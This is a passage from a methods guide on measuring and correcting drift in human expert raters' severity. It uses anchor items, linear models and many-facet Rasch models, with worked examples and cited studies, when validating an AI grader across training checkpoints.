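Developers who find drift can correct the figures afterwards, or tell the experts and ask them to return to the original standard. In Hoskens and Wilson's study, raters moved towards the mean while they received feedback through their table leaders. Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare them with raters who received no feedback, but the comparison was unsuccessful, probably because information spread among people at the same table. The study therefore doesn't show whether feedback caused the movement.

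Experts can also overcorrect after feedback. An expert who learns of a 0.3 shift towards strictness may become 0.1 too lenient in the next session. This isn't a serious problem if the developers keep measuring drift with anchor items, but they can't assume that the feedback restored the old standard.

Developers should base feedback on anchor items or reference grades, never on the gap between the experts' scores and the grader's. If experts hear that they are stricter than the grader, they may move towards the grader's scores, and the gap will narrow even if the grader was wrong. Feedback is best given between sessions, since a change of standard halfway through a session would mix two levels of severity in one average.

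Developers should remove from the anchor set any outputs they discuss with the experts, because the experts then know the expected grade. NAEP uses responses from earlier years both to qualify scorers during training and to monitor their consistency. In a campaign with the same few experts, the outputs used for training and for monitoring should be separate sets. Otherwise, the anchor items would mainly measure how well the experts remember the training.

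Sometimes neither feedback nor a correction is enough, for example when experts now understand a criterion completely differently. Donoghue and Sgammato describe two last resorts for an examination question, treating it as a different question on each occasion or dropping it. Developers could likewise leave the criterion out of the trend and start a new baseline for it, while still comparing the other criteria with the first session.

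## Statistical models that separate the expert's severity from the model's quality

Subtracting the drift on anchor items gives one correction for the whole group of experts. That is enough if each expert grades the same share of the outputs every time. But experts leave, join or take on less work, and the group's average severity then changes even if no individual's standard does. A statistical model can correct for this by estimating each expert's severity from all the grades at once.

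### A linear model of checkpoints and experts

The simplest model is

score = checkpoint effect + expert effect + noise

The checkpoint effect is the average quality of that checkpoint's outputs. The expert effect is the expert's severity, which is negative for a strict expert and assumed to stay constant. Software estimates the effects by bringing the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

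Suppose expert A grades all the outputs in the first session. In the second, A grades half and expert B, who is 0.4 points stricter, grades the other half. If quality rises by 0.2 points, the experts' mean changes by 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, so it shows no improvement. The gap between an accurate grader and the experts widens by 0.2 points, although neither the grader nor either expert has changed.

To recover the improvement, the model needs experts who overlap. In this example, the cells are mean scores:

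| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3.0 | 3.4 | – |
| Expert B | – | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Expert A grades checkpoints 1 and 2, and expert B grades checkpoints 2 and 3, so checkpoint 2 links their grades. On checkpoint 2, B scores 0.4 lower than A, so B's 3.2 on checkpoint 3 is equivalent to 3.6 from A. A gave checkpoint 1 a 3.0, so quality has risen by 0.6, not by 0.2. This works only if the developers divide checkpoint 2's outputs between A and B at random, or have both grade the same ones. Otherwise B may have scored lower because B received worse outputs.

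Without B's grades on checkpoint 2, we can't separate B's severity from the model's quality. B might be 0.4 stricter than A, with quality rising to 3.6, or exactly as strict as A, with quality falling to 3.2. Both explanations predict the same scores, so more grades of the same kind wouldn't help.

A chain can also be too weak to be useful. If A and B both grade the same 20 outputs and the noise in a single grade has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated difference in their severity has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/20), or 0.16. If they each grade a different 20, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across outputs, the standard error is 0.32. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, also stresses that the accuracy of linking separate tests depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the tests share.

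Chains can break even in very large datasets. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for British physicians. The full data were connected, as were all three of the three-sitting subsets it tested. Of the two subsets with only two sittings, one was connected, but the other split into 19 separate groups, and examiners in different groups could not be compared. Developers should therefore draw up the chain before each session, when they can still add any missing overlap.

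Overlap between experts cannot reveal a shift that they all share. The differences between them within a session stay the same, so the statistical model attributes the whole shift to the checkpoints. Detecting the shift requires anchor items, held-back outputs or another outside reference, such as questions with answers that a script can check. The grader can't serve as the reference, because the developers are trying to measure its accuracy.

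### A study of an interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito used the linear model to study an AI agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment company. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches and scored them on nine parts of a rubric. Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and scored about half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored part of a single batch.

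B's overall scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's on the same batches. The batch a recording came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

| Trend in overall score | Standard deviations per month |
|---|---|
| Raw average of all reviewers | 0.002 |
| Adjusted for reviewer severity | 0.102 |
| Reviewer A's scores alone | 0.124 |

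The raw average was flat because B's arrival and the agent's improvement nearly cancelled each other out. A's scores need no adjustment for severity, so their similar trend is a good check on the model.

A single severity correction for each reviewer would not have been enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency (delays in the agent's responses), but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. The two agreed on whether the video had frozen. B was more lenient about critical failures, and the share of recordings B flagged for them was 2.2 percentage points lower than A's in the same batches. The reviewers differed most on judgments of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether something had happened. In a re-validation campaign, developers should therefore estimate severity separately for the criteria that leave the most room for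 judgment.

The model's assumption of constant severity was only roughly true. Across the nine batches that both reviewers scored, the difference between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito consider the assumption good enough for a trend over several months but not for the level of a single batch. This is a bigger problem for developers who must decide from just two sessions whether to stop a run.

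Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that the adjusted trend also depends on the assumption that the two reviewers' standards did not shift together. They have some outside evidence of improvement, because candidates' support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical issues. But candidates may complain less for other reasons, so this evidence supports the direction of the trend but not its size.

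The agent was a deployed product that its developers updated occasionally, not a series of training checkpoints, and no grader was rewarding its answers. The arithmetic of a changing group of reviewers applies equally to checkpoints, but the difference of 0.79 standard deviations may not apply, since it comes largely from two people. The mix of candidates also changed during the study, which developers can avoid by using the same prompts at every checkpoint.

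### The many-facet Rasch model

The linear model assumes that severity changes every score by the same amount. This can't be right near the ends of a scale, because even a very lenient expert can't give more than the top mark. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, avoids the problem by predicting the odds of each score:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

| Symbol | Meaning |
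|---|---|
| n, i, j, k | The output, the criterion, the expert and the score |
| Pₙᵢⱼₖ | The probability that expert j gives output n a score of k on criterion i |
| θₙ | The quality of output n |
| δᵢ | The difficulty of criterion i |
| ρⱼ | The severity of expert j, which is positive here for a strict expert |
| τⱼₖ | The threshold between scores k − 1 and k for expert j |

The left-hand side compares the probability of a score with that of the score just below it. Better outputs make the higher score more likely, while difficult criteria and strict experts make it less likely. The thresholds describe how each expert uses the scale. If they are widely spread, the expert tends to avoid the highest and lowest scores. All these quantities are in logits, the units of log-odds.

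With a pass-or-fail criterion, an output one logit above the criterion's difficulty passes 73% of the time with an expert of average severity and 62% of the time with one who is half a logit stricter. For an output four logits above, the rates are 98% and 97%. If training raised quality from the lower level to the higher one, the gap in pass rates between the strict expert and an accurate grader of average severity would shrink from 11 percentage points to 1 even though neither grader had changed, and the linear model would not capture this.

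Analysts also have to choose a zero point for the scale. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, for instance, constrains the item difficulties to sum to zero and assumes that ability follows a normal distribution. Developers should fit the statistical model to all sessions together. If they fitted each session separately and set its average quality to zero, any improvement between checkpoints would vanish from the estimates.

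### A re-analysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI collected for research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 "policies", or ways of producing a summary. Most were language models, some trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two were baselines, one using summaries written by people and the other using the first three sentences of each article.

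By average rating, T5 was the best of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article. After adjustment for differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and above the human-written summaries. Some of the raters who had scored the model that now ranked first were unusually strict, and one of them rarely used the ends of the scale.

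This is weaker evidence than the change in rankings suggests. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a constant difference in severity should have affected the policies about equally. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each policy separately, because they couldn't solve a version that included the policies as a term. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so some of the reordering may come from the method. One of the human-feedback models had already moved up a place in a similar analysis without any terms for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

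The analysis did not model severity over time, so it provides no evidence about drift. But it uses the kind of data that a campaign produces, with few raters, several criteria and only one rater for many of the outputs.

### Letting severity change over time

To model drift, analysts can give each expert a separate severity ρⱼₜ for each session t. This adds many quantities to estimate, each from a small part of the data. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (2022), Uto makes the estimates steadier by assuming that severity in one period depends on severity in the last:

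ρⱼₜ ~ Normal(ρⱼ,ₜ₋₁, σⱼ)

The best guess for an expert's severity in the new session is therefore the old severity, and σⱼ describes how much that expert's severity typically changes between sessions. Suppose an expert appears 0.3 stricter in the new session's grades, with a standard error of 0.2. If σⱼ is 0.1 and the old severity is known exactly, the model treats most of this as noise and estimates a shift of 0.06. If σⱼ is 0.3, the estimate is 0.21. The model estimates σⱼ from the data, but with only a few sessions the result depends heavily on the analyst's initial assumption about σⱼ.

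Fitting the model requires the period in which each score was given, and enough overlap in what the raters score to link them. Uto tested it on simulated examinations with 100 to 500 candidates, 5 or 10 raters and 3 or 5 periods. It estimated severity more accurately than a version that treated each period's severity as independent, and the gain was larger when data were scarce. The typical error fell by 0.08 when every rater scored every candidate and by 0.12 when only two raters scored each one, on a scale where the raters' initial severities had a standard deviation of 1.

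Uto also had ten people score 134 student essays over four days, along with other raters who were told to drift in particular ways. Among the instructed raters, the model correctly showed one growing stricter, one growing more lenient and one whose severity alternated from day to day. Of the ten ordinary raters, one drifted fairly strongly, three changed gradually and the rest were roughly stable.

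Each rater in that experiment received the essays in a random order, so no day had systematically better essays than another. In a campaign with one checkpoint per session, the statistical model's initial assumptions would determine how much of a shared change in scores it attributed to severity and how much to quality. Uto's model assumes that all candidates come from the same distribution of ability, so if it were applied unchanged to such a campaign, it would tend to attribute some of the real improvement in the outputs to growing leniency. Developers should therefore give each checkpoint its own average quality in the statistical model and include anchor items or held-back outputs in the data.

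The model in Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, deals with changes inside a session. It adds a term for anchoring on the previous item:

expected extra severity = cⱼ × quality of the previous output

A positive cⱼ means that expert j grades more strictly after a good output (contrast), and a negative cⱼ means more leniently (assimilation). The model also lets the raters' ability to tell good work from bad change smoothly during the session, as it might with practice or fatigue. Fitting the model requires a record of the order in which each expert graded the outputs.

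Mignemi and colleagues simulated an examination about the size of a small grading campaign, with 5 raters, 30 candidates and 30 criteria. Three raters graded each candidate. The table gives the typical error in estimated ability, which had a standard deviation of about 2.4.

| Simulated data | Earlier many-facet model | New model without order effects | New model with order effects |
|---|---|---|---|
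| Order had no effect | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Order affected scores | 1.37 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Including order effects clearly helped when they existed and did little harm otherwise. Real data were less conclusive. In a study where 100 people each rated ten smells, people became better at distinguishing the smells until the eighth or ninth. In a clinical examination with five examiners, the range of plausible values for every examiner's anchoring effect included zero, although the order of marking was guessed from the order of the data. The model has no term for a change in average severity between sessions, so it can't replace Uto's model.

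### Using the adjusted grades to check the grader

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluations should estimate the quality of a model's answers, the difficulty of the items and the severity of the judges together. A campaign also has to compare the result with the grader's scores:

1. The developers fit the model to all the experts' grades, including those for anchor items and held-back outputs. They leave out the grader's scores so that its errors can't influence the estimates of quality.
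2. They choose a reference standard, such as expert A's severity in the first session.
3. They convert every expert's grade to that standard. In the linear model, this means subtracting the difference in severity. In a Rasch model, it means predicting the score that the reference expert would give.
4. They recompute the gap and the agreement at each checkpoint.
5. They repeat the whole calculation on many random resamples of the outputs, refitting the model each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is.

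In the example with experts A and B, B graded half the outputs in the second session and was 0.4 stricter than A. Adding 0.4 to B's grades raises the experts' mean by 0.2, which removes the false widening of the gap. If the estimate of B's severity has a standard error of 0.16, the correction adds a standard error of 0.08 to the mean. If the change in the gap also has a sampling error of 0.08, as in earlier examples, the combined standard error is about 0.11. Treating the adjusted grades as exact would make the result look more certain than it is.

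An error in B's estimated severity also affects every session that B took part in. It largely cancels when the developers compare two sessions where B graded the same share of outputs, but not when they compare either one with a session before B joined. Allowing for these shared errors changed Zhang and Esposito's estimate of the agent's total improvement only from 0.54 to 0.53 standard deviations. Their reviewers overlapped on nine batches, though, and the effect could be much larger in a campaign with little overlap between experts.

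The developers can't adjust a pass-or-fail verdict by subtracting 0.4, but they can use probabilities instead. If B fails an output that the grader passes, and the model estimates a probability of 0.3 that A would have passed it, the developers can count this as 0.3 of an agreement. Averaging over all outputs gives the expected agreement with A, and the same probabilities give the expected pass rate for kappa. Comparing the grader with the model's most likely verdict for each output would remove the ordinary noise in expert verdicts and make agreement look too high.

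Another approach is to measure the grader's severity on the experts' scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They first fitted a many-facet model to human ratings alone. Then they fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the resulting values, and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. Extra terms for particular items showed where each model departed from its general severity, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant.

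If a grader's severity on this scale fell from one checkpoint to the next in a campaign, the grader would be growing more generous relative to the experts, and the item terms could show which criteria were responsible. If the developers change the grader's model version, they should treat the new version as a separate rater. Sachdeva and Boudol could treat the human scale as fixed because each of the 70 comments they used for this comparison had more than 200 human ratings. But with one or two expert grades per output, the scale is uncertain, so the developers would have to re-estimate it in every resample.

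Adjusting for severity matters less when developers only want to choose between graders. Sunkavalli ranked language models by how closely they agreed with human essay scores, and tested whether the adjustment changed the ranking. A few neighbouring models swapped places, but no swap was larger than chance would produce.

### Are small groups of experts enough?

The precision of one expert's estimated severity depends mainly on how many outputs that expert grades and how many of them link to other experts' work. Having only three or four specialists is therefore less of a limitation than it may seem, even though examination boards developed these statistical models for large pools of raters. Zhang and Esposito obtained a precise estimate with two main reviewers because both scored hundreds of recordings.

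Three experts are too few to show how much severity varies among specialists in general, so they can't show how a replacement is likely to grade. Mignemi and colleagues recommend against estimating this distribution with a panel of about five. Having the same experts grade more outputs doesn't solve the problem. *CyclicJudge* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model judges, whose systematic biases average out only over more judges.

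Detailed models also divide the data too finely. With three experts, five sessions and ten criteria, a model with a separate severity for each combination has 150 to estimate. If the experts split 200 outputs equally in each session, each estimate rests on about 67 verdicts, and a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Even if nobody drifted, testing all 150 at the 5% level would flag seven or eight on average.

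A small campaign can use a much simpler model:

score = checkpoint effect + expert effect + session effect + noise

The session effect is the shift that all the experts share. With three experts and five sessions, the model has five checkpoint effects, two differences between experts and four shifts from the first session, or 11 quantities in all. The model can be solved only if some sessions include outputs from earlier checkpoints. For anchor items, the noise term must also allow for the similarity between two grades of the same output. If one expert's residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, move steadily in one direction, that expert is probably drifting separately, and the model needs an extra term for it.

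Anchor subtraction is better than a statistical model when the same experts grade equal shares of every session, the anchor items are a random sample, and most scores are well away from the ends of the scale. Constant differences between the experts then cancel when sessions are compared, so estimating them would not change the result. Subtraction is easier to check and relies on fewer assumptions. A model is worth the extra work when experts join or leave, their shares of the grading change, or scores approach the top of the scale.

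Developers who use a statistical model should still check it by doing the subtraction for any pair of sessions that the same experts graded in the same proportions. If the subtraction shows that these experts became 0.3 stricter and the model estimates 0.1, with standard errors of about 0.07, developers should look for the reason before using either figure to correct the gap. For example, the experts may have drifted on only some criteria, or the model may be wrongly attributing part of the shift to the checkpoints.
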